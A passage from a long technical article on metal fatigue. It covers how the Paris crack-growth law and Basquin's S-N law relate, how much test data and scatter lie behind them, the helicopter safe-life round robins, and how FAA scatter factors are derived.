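For a steel with a flow stress of 500 MPa and a stiffness of 210,000 MPa, the formula gives a growth rate between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ metres per cycle at a ΔK of 10 MPa√m. This is 5 to 24 times the rate of 10⁻⁸ given by the constants in the worked example of crack growth, C = 10⁻¹¹ and m = 3. That error is reasonable for a calculation that uses no fatigue data, but too large for scheduling inspections. The review describes such estimates as upper bounds. It also reports a good test of the exponent in a zirconium-based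 metallic glass, a metal without crystal grains. Its cracks left striations and grew in proportion to ΔK², as the formula predicts, but the coefficient was about 0.01 rather than 0.05 to 0.25.

The units alone give the same exponent. ΔK is a stress multiplied by the square root of a length, and growth per cycle is a length, so ΔK must be divided by a stress and then squared. But Ciavarella and colleagues point out that the units allow this stress to be the yield stress, the stiffness or a mixture of the two, and each choice ranks metals differently.

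Of the measured exponents given earlier, this prediction matches only those at the bottom of the range for ductile metals, which is 2 to 4. In ceramics, Ritchie (1991) found values from 12 to over 40. Doubling ΔK makes a crack grow 4 times as fast if m is 2, but about 1,000 times as fast if m is 10, a value that metals of low toughness approach.

More detailed physical models have not settled the value of the exponent. *Phase-Field Models for Fatigue Crack Growth* (2019) notes that Rice's analysis of a perfectly plastic metal also gives an exponent of 2, while simulations of individual dislocations (the line defects whose motion produces slip) gave values of 4 to 8.

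### Constants that depend on size

Around 1980, Barenblatt and Botvina used dimensional analysis to examine what an exponent other than 2 implies. They assumed that growth also depends on toughness, on the ratio R of minimum to maximum load, and on a dimension h of the specimen, such as its thickness. The units then require

da/dN = (ΔK/σ_y)² · Φ(ΔK/K_Ic, R, Z), with Z = σ_y√h / K_Ic

where Φ is an unknown function. Z compares the specimen with the plastic zone at fracture, since Z² is roughly the ratio of their sizes. A plate 25 mm thick has a Z of 0.8 if it is a steel with a yield stress of 500 MPa and a toughness of 100 MPa√m, and a Z of 4 if the figures are 1,500 and 60.

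In the middle range of growth rates, ΔK is small compared with toughness. If Φ settles to a fixed value as ΔK/K_Ic becomes small, that ratio drops out and m = 2. Barenblatt called this complete similarity. But Φ may instead keep varying as a power of the ratio, (ΔK/K_Ic)^α, however small the ratio gets. This is incomplete similarity, and it gives

m = 2 + α, C = Φ₁ / (σ_y² · K_Ic^α)

where α and Φ₁ both depend on R and Z. Dimensional analysis cannot supply α, so someone has to measure it. More awkwardly, Z contains the size of the specimen, so C and m may change between a small laboratory plate and a large structure made of the same steel. Ciavarella and colleagues add a reservation about the mathematics. Nobody can follow ΔK all the way down to zero, because the crack stops at the threshold first, so the power law can only be an approximation over a middle range.

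Barenblatt and Botvina supported the idea with tests on 4340 steel, in which m rose with thickness. In 2005 Ritchie compared the idea with data from many more steels, with yield stresses from 433 to 2,035 MPa, all tested at room temperature with the load falling to about zero in each cycle. The exponent m also rose with Z, whether h was the width or the thickness, though with considerable scatter.

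Ritchie attributed the trend to a change in how the crack advances. When Z is below about 3, the plastic zone is large relative to the specimen, blunting dominates, and m falls towards 2. When Z is higher, the surrounding metal restricts plastic flow at the tip, which raises the stress there. Grains may then split, separate along their boundaries or tear as small voids join up, so the crack advances by these brittle modes as well as by blunting. The brittle modes become much more frequent as the load approaches the toughness, which steepens the line. Exponents well above 3 occurred almost entirely in steels with a toughness below about 60 MPa√m.

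This is persuasive evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about the effect of size. Z rises with a specimen's thickness, but it also rises when the steel is stronger or less tough, and the steels in the comparison differed nearly fivefold in strength. Much of the trend could therefore come from the choice of steel. The tests on 4340 steel are a more direct check, but they cover only one alloy.

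Ciavarella and colleagues found that how the exponent changes with Z depends on the material. It rises steeply in aluminium alloys, less steeply in stronger steels and hardly at all in low-carbon steel, and it falls in concrete. Whether it rises or falls seemed to depend on the ratio of stiffness to yield stress, with the switch near 1,000, but this pattern comes from only six groups of data. They concluded that the power laws are "a guide, and no more than this".

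They also found that C and m are not independent. In steels, a higher exponent goes with a lower coefficient. Tanaka's formula for ductile steels, which they quote, can be written as

da/dN = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ · (ΔK/32.12)^m

so that the lines for different steels cross near a ΔK of 32 MPa√m. With m = 3 this gives a C of 5 × 10⁻¹². Some such correlation would arise even without any physical cause, because lines of different slope drawn through the same cloud of data must cross somewhere inside it. In concrete the correlation runs the other way.

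The best reply to these criticisms is that much of the variation disappears when engineers correct for crack closure. The Boeing group had already noticed in the late 1950s that growth curves for different metals nearly coincide if ΔK is divided by stiffness. In the 1990s Hertzberg removed the effect of closure as well and proposed

da/dN = b · (ΔK_eff / (E√b))³

where b is the distance that atoms move in one unit of slip, about a quarter of a nanometre in steel. For a stiffness of 210,000 MPa the formula implies a C of about 7 × 10⁻¹², close to the value from Tanaka's correlation, with no constant fitted to that particular steel. The extra length b is what allows an exponent other than 2 to satisfy the units. Paris and two colleagues found satisfactory agreement with measurements, and Ciavarella and colleagues accept that the equation appears to hold for steels and aluminium alloys, though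 certainly not for ceramics or concrete. But agreement with data is its main support, and users must still determine how much of each cycle the crack spends closed.

Ciavarella softened the criticism further in a later comment on the tribute page. Jones and colleagues had shown that long cracks grow at similar rates in many steels that differ in microstructure, composition and yield stress. Ciavarella replied that under dimensional analysis C and m can depend on many things but don't have to, and that in such cases engineers are right to treat them as material properties.

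### From the Paris law to an S-N curve

The Paris law can produce Basquin's law if every part starts with a crack of the same length. Integrating from a₀ to a₁ as before, but with a general exponent, gives

N = [a₀^(1−m/2) − a₁^(1−m/2)] / [(m/2 − 1) · C · (Y√π)^m] · Δσ^(−m)

for any m other than 2. Everything in front of Δσ is constant, so this is N = c·S^(−k) with k = m. The final length does depend on the stress, because a more heavily loaded part breaks at a shorter crack, but this matters little when a₀ is much smaller than a₁.

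The derivation works for parts that contain crack-like flaws when they enter service. Design curves for welded steel joints, for example, commonly have an exponent of 3. The derivation fails for smooth parts, where the plausible value of k given earlier was 10, because much of their life passes before they have a crack to which the Paris law applies. Schijve notes that this initiation period can take up most of the life at stresses just above the fatigue limit. According to Fatemi's *LEFM & Crack Growth Approach*, initiation can take anywhere from none of the life to almost all of it.

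When initiation and growth follow power laws with different exponents, the slope of the total life is an average of the two exponents, weighted by each stage's share of the life. For example, if initiation has an exponent of 12 and takes 80% of the life, and growth has an exponent of 3 and takes 20%, the slope is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 3, or 10.2. The shares change with the stress, so the combined curve bends slightly, and a Basquin line through it is an approximation even if both stages follow their power laws exactly. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) isolates the initiation life by subtracting the growth life, calculated from the Paris law, from the measured total, and then fits Basquin's law to the remainder.

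A different growth law comes closer for smooth steel. Ciavarella and colleagues cite one for short cracks, in which the rate is proportional to crack length and to the eighth power of stress:

da/dN = H · Δσ⁸ · a, which integrates to N = ln(a₁/a₀) / (H · Δσ⁸)

This is Basquin's law with k = 8. But the eighth power came from tests, so the derivation gets Basquin's exponent from another law whose exponent had to be measured.

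Miner's rule also follows from any growth law that is a function of stress multiplied by a function of crack length. The stress then affects only how fast the crack passes through each length. If the starting length a₀ and final length a₁ are the same at every stress, a given number of cycles at one stress always uses up the same fraction of the crack's life, and the fractions add up to one in any order. The Paris law has this form, so the fact that a heavy load can delay later growth counts against it as well as against Miner's rule.

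In the integrated law, for a fixed life and a long final crack, the permitted stress range varies as a₀^(1/m − 1/2). With m = 3, a starting crack ten times as long lowers the permitted stress by 32%. The same change in length lowers the stress needed to reach the threshold or cause sudden fracture by 68%, because both conditions contain √a. Ciavarella found it hard to believe that crack size should have a much weaker effect between these two limits. One possible explanation is that C increases with crack size and that few laboratories have tested a wide enough range of sizes to notice. If so, laboratory data would underestimate how fast large cracks grow.

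Basquin's law may not be more empirical than the Paris law. In *A generalized dimensional analysis approach to fatigue crack growth*, Ciavarella, Paggi and Carpinteri suggest that Basquin's exponent may depend less on specimen size than the Paris exponent does, but they leave it to others to test this.

### Can anyone calculate C and m without a test?

Several theories derive an exponent, but usually from another that is just as hard to obtain. Chan's model of crack growth gives m = 2/b, where b here is the exponent in a law relating plastic strain to life at high loads. For many metals b is near one half, which gives m = 4, but engineers find b by fatigue testing. *Subcritical crack growth* (2008) assumes that damage ahead of the crack tip builds up as a power γ of the local stress. In *A mesoscopic approach to subcritical fatigue crack growth* (2016), m equals γ above a critical value of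 γ and 6 − 2γ below it. The two formulas agree at γ = 2, where m is also 2, as in the simple blunting model. That paper describes calculating γ for a given material from first principles as still challenging. *On the dependency of the parameters of fatigue crack growth* (2014) relates m to the roughness of the crack's path but leaves out plasticity.

Computer models of whole components have a similar limitation. The 2019 phase-field model, which represents a crack as a narrow band of damaged material, reproduces the Paris law with an adjustable exponent. *A phase field model for high-cycle fatigue* (2023) ties the slope of the S-N curve to an exponent chosen to match tests. Such models can show how a crack will turn or branch in a complicated part, but the user has to supply the fatigue constants.

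Recent theory has made more progress with plastics and glasses than with metals. Mäkinen, Tuokkola and colleagues (2025), in *Crack propagation by activated avalanches during creep and fatigue*, treated a crack front as a line that heat helps over a series of energy barriers. They used acrylic glass because its transparency let them film the front. A formula fitted to cracks under constant load poorly predicted growth under cyclic load at low K. It worked when they added a length to the crack to represent its loading history. With R = 0.1, their fit makes a 3 mm crack grow as if it were about 10 mm longer. The added length matched the size of the damaged zone they observed ahead of the tip, a measurement they had not used in the fit.

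In this theory the power law is an approximation. The fitted constants for steady load imply a local exponent of about 11 near the critical K and about 24 at half that value, so a straight line on log-log axes would fit only over a short range. Mäkinen and colleagues also fit published data for a steel, but with a different barrier constant, and they leave open whether one exponent in the barrier formula applies to all materials.

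*Modeling the Fatigue Behavior of Amorphous Polymers* (Ginzburg, Gendelman and Zaccone, 2026) derives an exponent for Basquin's law. The first half of each load cycle heats the plastic by an amount proportional to S², where S is the load. The warmer plastic flows slightly more easily in the second half, so it does not return exactly to its original shape. The leftover strain is proportional to the load times the heating, or S³. If the plastic fails once the leftover strain adds up to a fixed total, the number of cycles to failure, N, varies as S^(−3).

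The predicted slope agreed reasonably well with tests on three plastics. The predicted lives are a weaker test of the theory, because the one fitted quantity, a measure of energy lost per cycle, varied enough between the plastics to change the life about twentyfold. The theory also assumes uniform material without cracks, and its exponent is at the bottom of the usual range of 3 to 12. It is of little use for metals, where the damage starts in a few slip bands.

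Even in a simulation that tracks every atom, the origin of an exponent can remain unclear. Bhaumik and Sastry (2026), in *Fatigue failure in two-dimensional glasses under cyclic shear deformation*, measured how the number of cycles to failure grows as the strain approaches the fatigue limit from above. The exponent was close to −1 in two dimensions but −2 in earlier three-dimensional work, and they had no explanation for the difference. When they added a soft spot to fix where failure would begin, the failure times still varied widely.

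For metals, *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) describes the Paris constants as averages over the processes active at the crack tip. Different mixtures of processes could give the same C and m, so the mixture cannot be inferred from the constants alone. *A review on data-driven constitutive laws for solids* (2024) reports that researchers still typically describe fatigue with empirical laws calibrated on large sets of tests. *Comparison of Random Forest and Neural Network Framework* (2023) uses machine learning to predict crack growth in nickel superalloys from their composition, properties and environment, but such models still have to learn the relation from earlier measurements.

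Nobody can yet calculate C and m reliably for an untested alloy. Engineers given a new ductile steel would know from the mechanism that they should plot growth rate against ΔK, and that the plot should be roughly straight in the middle and bend near the threshold and the toughness. They could take Tanaka's crossing point at 32 MPa√m as a starting estimate and expect an exponent between 2 and 4. But at a ΔK of 8, which might apply for much of a crack's life, exponents of 2 and 4 give growth rates that differ by a factor of 16, so the engineers would still need a test to find the actual rate.

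## How much test data lies behind the fatigue laws, and how well do they predict?

Laboratories have run many tests to find the constants in the fatigue laws. One of the first large programmes after Wöhler's grew out of American worries about aircraft parts during the First World War. *An Investigation of the Fatigue of Metals* (Moore and Kommers, 1921) describes tests on ten irons and steels, most of them in two or more heat treatments. Moore and Kommers planned to continue each series until a specimen had survived 100 million reversals of stress. Basquin sat on the advisory committee. The main purpose was to find out whether a steel's ordinary properties, such as hardness and strength in a single pull, would predict its resistance to repeated stress. If they had, much of this slow testing would have been unnecessary.

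Sixty years later, Young and Ekvall (1981), in *Reliability of Fatigue Testing*, pooled results for aluminium, titanium, steel and nickel. Their constant-load data came from 2,417 aluminium specimens in 553 groups, and their varied-load data came from about 5,000 specimens in 1,288 groups. The average group contained only about four specimens.

Four specimens are too few to estimate scatter well, though they give a usable estimate of typical life. Suppose lives under one load have a standard deviation of 40%. The average of four tests is then uncertain by about 20%, which is good enough for many purposes, but the standard deviation calculated from those tests could easily be 25% or 55%. Young and Ekvall tried several formulas for the distribution of standard deviations among their groups, and none was best for every set of groups.

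Engineers had complained for decades about how little testing lay behind fatigue curves. In 1942 Almen, of General Motors, wrote in *Facts and Fallacies of Stress Determination* that every published curve rested on too few specimens. He compared fatigue results to mortality data and remarked that nobody would trust a life-insurance company that set its premiums from a dozen random people. *On the Statistical Nature of Fatigue* (1952) explains that so little was known about scatter because conventional tests were not designed to measure it. A laboratory with 20 specimens could test them at many stress levels to locate the S-N line, or all at one level to measure the scatter around it, and most laboratories chose to locate the line.

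### The same test, repeated

The best-known exception is a set of crack-growth tests at Purdue University, reported in *The Statistical Nature of Fatigue Crack Propagation* (1978). Virkler, Hillberry and Goel grew cracks in 68 sheets of 2024 aluminium, all from the same lot and under the same load. They dried the air around the crack, held the load to within 0.3%, and tested the sheets in random order. Through a microscope, they recorded the number of cycles at 164 crack lengths in each sheet, with an average length error of just over 0.001 mm. Almost all the remaining variation in crack growth must therefore have come from the metal.

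The cracks started with a half-length of 9 mm and took an average of 234,573 cycles to reach 36.2 mm, with a standard deviation of only about 4%. But in almost every test the crack suddenly sped up or slowed down, as if it had met a patch of unusually weak or tough aluminium. The patches seemed to vary from under 1 mm to perhaps 10 mm in length. In some sheets, the crack also grew faster or slower than average throughout the test. Virkler and colleagues concluded that this alloy follows smooth growth equations only on a very coarse scale.

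They then calculated the number of cycles from the measured growth rates. The average, 235,717 cycles, was almost exactly right, but the standard deviation was only about a third of the real one. This is probably because the calculation let fast and slow steps cancel, whereas in a real sheet some of the difference in speed persists. When they assumed instead that a crack stays two standard deviations faster than average throughout, they overestimated the spread. Such a crack would reach 31 mm in 140,221 cycles, while the corresponding figure from the tests was 195,632.

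Ostergaard and Hillberry (1983) did better by fitting a growth equation to each specimen separately, which reproduced each record of crack length very accurately. The fitted constants differed between specimens but lay along a nearly straight line when plotted against each other, and Ostergaard and Hillberry used that line to predict the overall scatter well. An engineer can't fit the equation to a crack that has yet to grow, and has only the range of constants found in other cracks. Wu and Ni, in *Statistical Aspects of Some Fatigue Crack Growth Data*, later added three sets of repeated tests on a similar aluminium alloy, one of them under random loads.

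Lives vary much more when the specimen starts without a crack, especially at low stress. Everett, Bartlett and Elber (1990), in *Probabilistic Fatigue Methodology for Six Nines Reliability*, list tests on steel specimens with a small drilled hole. At a peak stress of 827 MPa, three specimens broke after 7,056, 7,306 and 7,434 cycles. At 414 MPa, three broke after about 117,000, 207,000 and 839,000 cycles, and a fourth had not broken after 10 million. Designers keep most service loads in the low-stress region so that parts last, but this is also where the result of one test is least useful for predicting the next.

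### Other batches, other laboratories, new materials

Repeated tests on one batch of metal don't show how well the results apply to another batch. The most thorough comparisons between batches again use 2024 aluminium, a standard alloy for aircraft skins. In *Variability of fatigue crack growth properties for 2024-T3 aluminium alloy*, Oldersma and Wanhill (1996) re-examined Dutch tests from 1966 on sheet from seven manufacturers. Batches from the same manufacturer differed about as much as batches from different manufacturers. American measurements from 1958, made on different machines with specimens of a different size, fell within the range of the Dutch results for similar loads.

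The metal may also change with time. American laboratories tested the same batch of sheet, made before 1949, for reports published in 1969 and 1988, and cracks grew slightly faster in the later tests. The difference was no larger than is usual between batches. Slower cycling sped up growth a little in ordinary air. Oldersma and Wanhill still call the effects of age and batch significant, because a log-log plot makes them look smaller than they are.

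This is good agreement, and it covers most of what an engineer needs for flat sheet of a familiar alloy. Older results for steel were rougher. Almen plotted data from several laboratories on one alloy steel together, and the points formed a broad band. He doubted the data for a second steel because several of the reported test stresses were far above the stress that would break the metal in a single pull.

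Almen was more concerned about applying results from specimens to machine parts. A polished specimen might withstand repeated stress at half the metal's static strength or more, while a part made of the same metal, with corners, tool marks and internal stresses from manufacture, might withstand less than a tenth. Car designers therefore used limits learned from experience. They allowed a calculated stress of about 140 MPa in a crankshaft and 620 MPa in a valve spring, and still tested every new part. Almen considered a calculated stress meaningless until someone interpreted it using such experience.

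Old fatigue data is of little help in predicting the life of metal parts made by a new process such as 3D printing. Berez, Sheridan and Saldana printed many stainless steel parts at once, as a factory would, and found extreme variation in their fatigue lives. Some of the variation correlated with where in the machine each specimen was built, which a handbook curve for the same steel in rolled form doesn't account for. Many results have been published for printed parts in the most common titanium alloy. But according to Wietecha-Reiman and Palmer (2024), in *Developing Statistical Tools to Analyze Contributions to the Fatigue Performance*, inconsistent reporting of details such as how the material was processed makes it hard to derive reliable design values from these results.

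### Lives under mixed loads

For parts under mixed loads, the accuracy of an estimate also depends on Miner's rule. Cardrick and Pike's *A Method of Calculating the Safe Fatigue Life of Compact, Highly-Stressed Components* compares the rule's predictions with more than 300 tests in 30 conditions. The aluminium, titanium and steel specimens included lugs, which are eyes that take a load through a pin, and plates with open holes. The loads followed patterns from aeroplanes and helicopters. On average, the specimens lasted 2.8 times as long as Miner's rule predicted, and the lugs 3.6 times as long.

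Underestimating fatigue life is safe but wasteful. Much of the error arises because a heavy load stretches the metal at the edge of a hole. When the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched part, and this compression protects it from later loads. Cardrick and Pike developed a method that starts from the same S-N data but corrects for this effect and for another interaction between loads. On average, the specimens lasted 1.1 times as long as this method predicted.

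The new method did worse than its average on lugs made of a nickel-chromium-molybdenum steel, where its estimated lives were between 1.5 and 10 times too long. At worst, a part with an estimated life of 10,000 hours would have broken after 1,000. Among the other estimates, only 5% were too long by a factor of 1.5 or more. Cardrick and Pike had used these kinds of specimen to develop the method, so the comparison is an easier test than a new design would be. They write that the literature is full of methods that worked in the conditions they were devised for and failed elsewhere, and that they always look for some test data before relying on an estimate.

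Engineers normally use Miner's rule for less demanding predictions than these comparisons tested. They first test the structure under a realistic mix of loads, then use the rule only to convert the measured life to the slightly different mix met in service. Much of the error cancels because the rule is wrong by a similar factor for both mixes.

Miner's rule can also overestimate life, which is the dangerous error. Everett and colleagues tested their drilled steel specimens under Felix/28, a standard sequence of 161,034 load cycles based on flights by two European helicopters, and under the same loads sorted from smallest to largest. Miner's rule ignores order, so it gave the same life for both sequences, which was rather too long for the realistic one and rather too short for the sorted one. A crack-growth calculation that included Elber's closure correction gave different lives for the two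 sequences, although its lives for the realistic one were at the long end of the measured results. The calculation started from a crack 0.013 mm long, the median of flaws measured at 34 places where cracks had begun. The largest of those flaws was about 25 times as long as the smallest, and the calculated life can be sensitive to the starting length chosen.

### The shortest lives

The comparisons so far mostly concern typical lives. An airline or an air force cares much more about the shortest ones, since it has to retire every part before the weakest part in the fleet breaks. Tests seldom measure lives that short, so engineers fit a formula to the lives they have measured and extrapolate.

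Plaskitt, Wynn-Jones and Halfpenny, in *Weibull or Lognormal Distribution to Characterize Fatigue Life Scatter* (2025), began with 18 aluminium specimens that Schijve and Jacobs tested at a single stress in 1955. The lives ranged from 636,000 to 2,368,000 cycles. One common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the life follows the ordinary bell curve. Another is the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of failure by N cycles is

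F(N) = 1 − exp[−((N − γ)/η)^β]

Here η sets the scale of the lives, β sets their spread, and γ is an initial period during which nothing can fail. The value of γ is zero in the two-parameter version and is estimated from the data in the three-parameter version.

All of these pass reasonably close to the 18 points. The fitted lognormal puts the median life at about 1.29 million cycles and the two-parameter Weibull puts it at about 1.36 million, a difference of 6%. Further down they separate:

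| Chance of failure | Lognormal | Two-parameter Weibull | Three-parameter Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 522,000 | 364,000 | 583,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 388,000 | 177,000 | 526,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 303,000 | 86,000 | 510,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 203,000 | 20,500 | 504,000 |

These differences come from the shape of each formula. For small probabilities, the two-parameter Weibull reduces to a power law, F ≈ (N/η)^β. With the fitted β of about 3.2, every tenfold cut in the accepted risk divides the life by 10^(1/3.2), or 2.05. In the lognormal, the first tenfold cut divides the life by 1.35, and each further cut divides it by less. In the three-parameter Weibull, the life levels off at γ, here 503,000 cycles, as the accepted risk shrinks.

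Suppose an operator retires parts at 303,000 cycles, expecting one in 10,000 to fail before then. If the two-parameter Weibull is the true distribution, about one in 180 will fail. No specimen broke before 636,000 cycles, so the tests can't be used to tell which estimate is right. Schijve and the Israeli engineer Abraham Brot, who analysed the same data, both thought 18 results were too few to decide. The disagreement matters in practice because Boeing has used the two-parameter Weibull for its structures, while Airbus reportedly relies largely on the lognormal.

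In 2017 Brot called for 60 identical tests to settle the matter, but two years later no organisation had offered to run them. He instead combined 86 existing results for various aluminium alloys, scaled them to a common life, and found that a Weibull distribution fitted them much better. But he had left out the four longest lives from the 1955 set, which favours a Weibull because it makes the short lives stand out more. It is also hard to know which scatter the curve describes, because the results come from several alloys and types of specimen.

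Plaskitt and colleagues then found a better data set in their own company's records: 371 tests on a steel used for aircraft landing gear. One laboratory had run all the tests between 2000 and 2010, on nearly identical specimens, with the peak stress the same to within 1%. Even so, the longest-lasting specimen ran for about 200 times the shortest life, and it had not broken when its test stopped. All three formulas fitted the middle 80% of the results well. The two-parameter Weibull clearly fitted the lower tail worst, because its curve dropped towards zero where there were no failures to support it.

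For this steel, the tests count against the two-parameter Weibull but provide less evidence for choosing between the lognormal and the three-parameter Weibull. Plaskitt and colleagues recommend the lognormal, but they reject the three-parameter Weibull mainly on principle, because γ depends so heavily on the shortest life and a longer series of tests would probably include a shorter one. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, the three-parameter Weibull gives a life 3.5 times that of the lognormal, but only about one in 27 test programmes of this size would include a failure that rare.

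The steel specimens also came from 14 batches, one of which supplied eight of the ten longest lives and one of the ten shortest. A formula fitted to all the specimens therefore describes those 14 batches and might not fit the next delivery of steel. A result for one steel at one stress doesn't settle the question for aluminium either. Boeing made its choice because it defined failure as the appearance of a detectable crack and wanted to allow for the possibility that a part might have one from the start. Plaskitt and colleagues accept that this makes sense for joints, whereas a test that runs until the specimen breaks in two always takes some cycles.

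### Six safe lives for one part

Estimating a safe life for a real component combines all these steps. Cardrick and Pike describe how the US Army tried, around 1980, to find out how much the result depends on who does the calculation. The Army invited the main helicopter manufacturers to calculate a safe life for a pitch link, a rod in the rotor controls that carries load along its length. Every company received the same design details and the same results from constant-load fatigue tests. Each had to choose an S-N curve to fit those results, allow for scatter, and work out the life.

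The six safe lives were 58, 191, 470, 6,450, 22,523 and 24,570 hours, so the longest was 424 times the shortest. On a helicopter that flies 500 hours a year, one company would have replaced the link after six weeks and another after 49 years. Cardrick and Pike later got 590 hours with their own method. Because the problem was hypothetical, there was no service record to check the answers against, so the exercise showed how much they disagreed but not how large their errors were.

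Reasonable engineers can differ this much because life depends steeply on stress. They may allow for scatter by reducing either the metal's assumed strength or the calculated life, and both methods have precedents. For a smooth steel part whose S-N exponent is 10, dividing the strength by 1.5 shortens the calculated life 58-fold (1.5¹⁰ = 57.7), whereas British practice for a full-scale test of an airframe divides the life by only 3⅓. Cardrick and Pike note that a factor on stress suits the flat part of an S-N curve, where lives scatter enormously, but gives needlessly short lives on the steep part.

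Everett and colleagues describe a later exercise that separated the sources of disagreement. The Army then had almost 8,000 helicopters, each with about 100 parts whose failure could bring it down. With nearly a million such parts in service, it wanted each to have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Several manufacturers and the Army worked through the same problem in stages. In the first stage they all used a prescribed S-N curve, loads and amounts of scatter, and they got about the same answers, so the arithmetic was not the source of the disagreement.

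In the second stage the participants received six test results for the drilled steel specimens, about as many as a manufacturer would normally have for a full-size part, and fitted their own curves of the form

N = A · (S − S_e)^(−B)

This is Basquin's law with the fatigue limit, S_e, subtracted from the stress. S_e is hard to estimate because, like the floor of a neural network's loss, it lies beyond most of the data. The companies' values of S_e differed by almost 20%. Their typical lives still agreed to within a factor of three under severe loads. When all the companies scaled the loads down by 30%, the lives differed by a factor of almost 30.

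The curve from the first stage shows how this happens. It had A = 500,000 and B = 1.518, with stress in ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch; 1 ksi is 6.9 MPa). If two engineers use these values but put the fatigue limit at 40 and 48 ksi, they predict similar lives at a stress of 100 ksi, 1,000 and 1,240 cycles. At 50 ksi they predict about 15,000 and 175,000 cycles. At 45 ksi, the first engineer expects the part to break after 43,000 cycles and the second expects it never to break.

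The gap widened to a factor of nearly 60 for the life at a one-in-a-million risk. The companies had assumed different amounts of scatter in the fatigue limit and extended that scatter to higher stresses in different ways. If the limit is 40 ksi with a standard deviation of 2.8 ksi, one engineer may keep 2.8 ksi all along the curve, while another may use 7% of the stress, or 7 ksi at 100 ksi, and get shorter safe lives. Six test results are too few to determine which is right, and Everett and colleagues called for a common method.

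The last stage compared the typical lives the companies predicted with tests under the Felix/28 helicopter loads. Every prediction was too long, which is the dangerous direction, but by no more than a factor of about 4. Everett and colleagues describe a difference of that size as generally reasonable in current practice, and it is a respectable result for predicting life under thousands of different loads from six constant-load tests. However, the comparison used fairly heavy loads, for which the companies had already agreed with one another. Under the lighter loads that caused the 30-fold gap, specimens may take too long to break for anyone to check the predictions.

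The companies have kept their own methods. *Usage Spectrum Contribution to Rotorcraft Dynamic Component Reliability* (2024) reports that these can still give vastly different lives from the same inputs, and cites the round robin as evidence. The Army's target is still a one-in-a-million risk of failure, and *Six Nines Reliable Army Fatigue Critical Component Using Operational Loads Data* (2024) notes that engineers generally assume the older safe-life methods come near it. With tests on the right alloy and loads like those in service, engineers can estimate a typical life to within a factor of a few, but demonstrating a one-in-a-million risk by direct testing is impractical. To do so with 95% confidence, a laboratory would have to run about three million parts to the proposed life without a failure, compared with about 7,400 specimens in Young and Ekvall's whole collection.

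## What do safety factors and inspections add to the fatigue laws?

Testing three million parts is impractical, so engineers test one or two and divide the measured life by a scatter factor. A wing that lasts 40,000 hours in a test might be approved to fly for 8,000, a factor of five. The scatter factor matters most for safe-life parts, which operators retire at a fixed age whether or not they have cracked.

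### Deriving the scatter factor

Suppose that lives are lognormal, and that the base-10 logarithm of life has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A laboratory tests n parts and averages the logarithms of their lives. That average misses μ by a random amount with variance σ²/n. The next part to enter service misses μ by its own random amount, with variance σ². The two errors are independent, so the gap between the test average and the new part's log life has variance

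σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

An engineer who wants a margin of z standard deviations subtracts zσ√(1 + 1/n) from the average. Subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing, so

permitted life = test life / 10^(zσ√(1 + 1/n))

The unknown mean μ no longer appears in the formula, so it works even for a single test. Impellizzeri (1966), in *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life*, eliminated the unknown quantities in a similar way and used tests of 120 aluminium structures to estimate the scatter.

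With z = 3 and one test, the factor is 3.9 for a σ of 0.14, which is usual for aluminium structures. It is 11.5 for a σ of 0.25, the value for the strongest steels. The factor rises quickly because σ is in the exponent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same formula with a larger z, 3.511, in *AC 23-13A* (2005), its guidance on metal fatigue in small aeroplanes. That leaves a chance of about one in 4,500 that a component will develop a detectable crack before its safe life ends, compared with one in 740 for z = 3. At this z, the factor is 4.96 after one full-scale test of an aluminium structure and 17.4 after one test of the strongest steel. A second test lowers the factor for aluminium to 4.00. The FAA generally counts the left and right sides of a wing as two tests, so testing one complete wing is enough for a factor of 4.

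Less direct evidence requires a larger factor. For an aluminium structure with a measured or calculated life of 40,000 hours, the guidance gives these results:

| Evidence | Scatter factor | Permitted life (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale test, two specimens | 4.00 | 10,000 |
| Full-scale test, one specimen | 4.96 | 8,060 |
| Test of a component, three specimens | 5.55 | 7,210 |
| Calculation from S-N data | 8.0 | 5,000 |

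Only the first two factors come straight from the formula. For three specimens the formula gives 3.70, and the FAA multiplies this by 1.5 for a component test because such a test leaves out much of the surrounding structure. The FAA does not derive the factor of 8 in its guidance, but supports it with satisfactory service experience and lists reasons why a calculation needs a larger factor than a test. For example, a part under mixed loads may fail when the Miner's rule fractions add up to anything from 0.5 to 2, and handbook curves may not allow for the notches and joints of a real part.

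The formula also treats σ as known. The FAA usually takes it from historical data, because running enough full-scale tests on a new design costs too much. If the true σ of an aluminium structure were 0.20 instead of 0.14, a factor of 4.96 would leave a chance of about one in 140 rather than one in 4,500.

The disagreement over tails also affects the safety factor. *On the Development of Statistical Knock-Down Factors for WFD Assessment* (Rissardo and Chaves, 2023) cites a review of test data that found both a lognormal with σ = 0.14 and a Weibull with a shape parameter of 4 reasonable for aluminium. Even if engineers knew the typical life exactly, limiting the risk to one in 4,500 would require a factor of 3.1 with the lognormal and 7.5 with the Weibull.

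A factor on life also gives less protection against errors in stress than its size suggests. For a smooth steel part with an S-N exponent of 10, a stress 17% higher than expected divides the life by 4.8, which uses up nearly all of a factor of 4.96. To limit this problem, the FAA's standard load tables for small aeroplanes already use load frequencies 1.5 standard deviations above average.

For airliners, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) starts from a factor of 3 on one test. To use this factor, a manufacturer must know from similar parts how the new part carries load and is likely to fail, control the quality of materials and production, and test a full-scale article that represents the production part. A manufacturer who cannot meet all these conditions must justify another factor of at least 3. Further adjustments cover material scatter, the severity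 of the loads and the number of tests, unless the design already allows for them. Without any such allowance, a factor of 3 on one test with σ = 0.14 would leave about a one in 125 chance of early failure.

### The British factor of 3⅓

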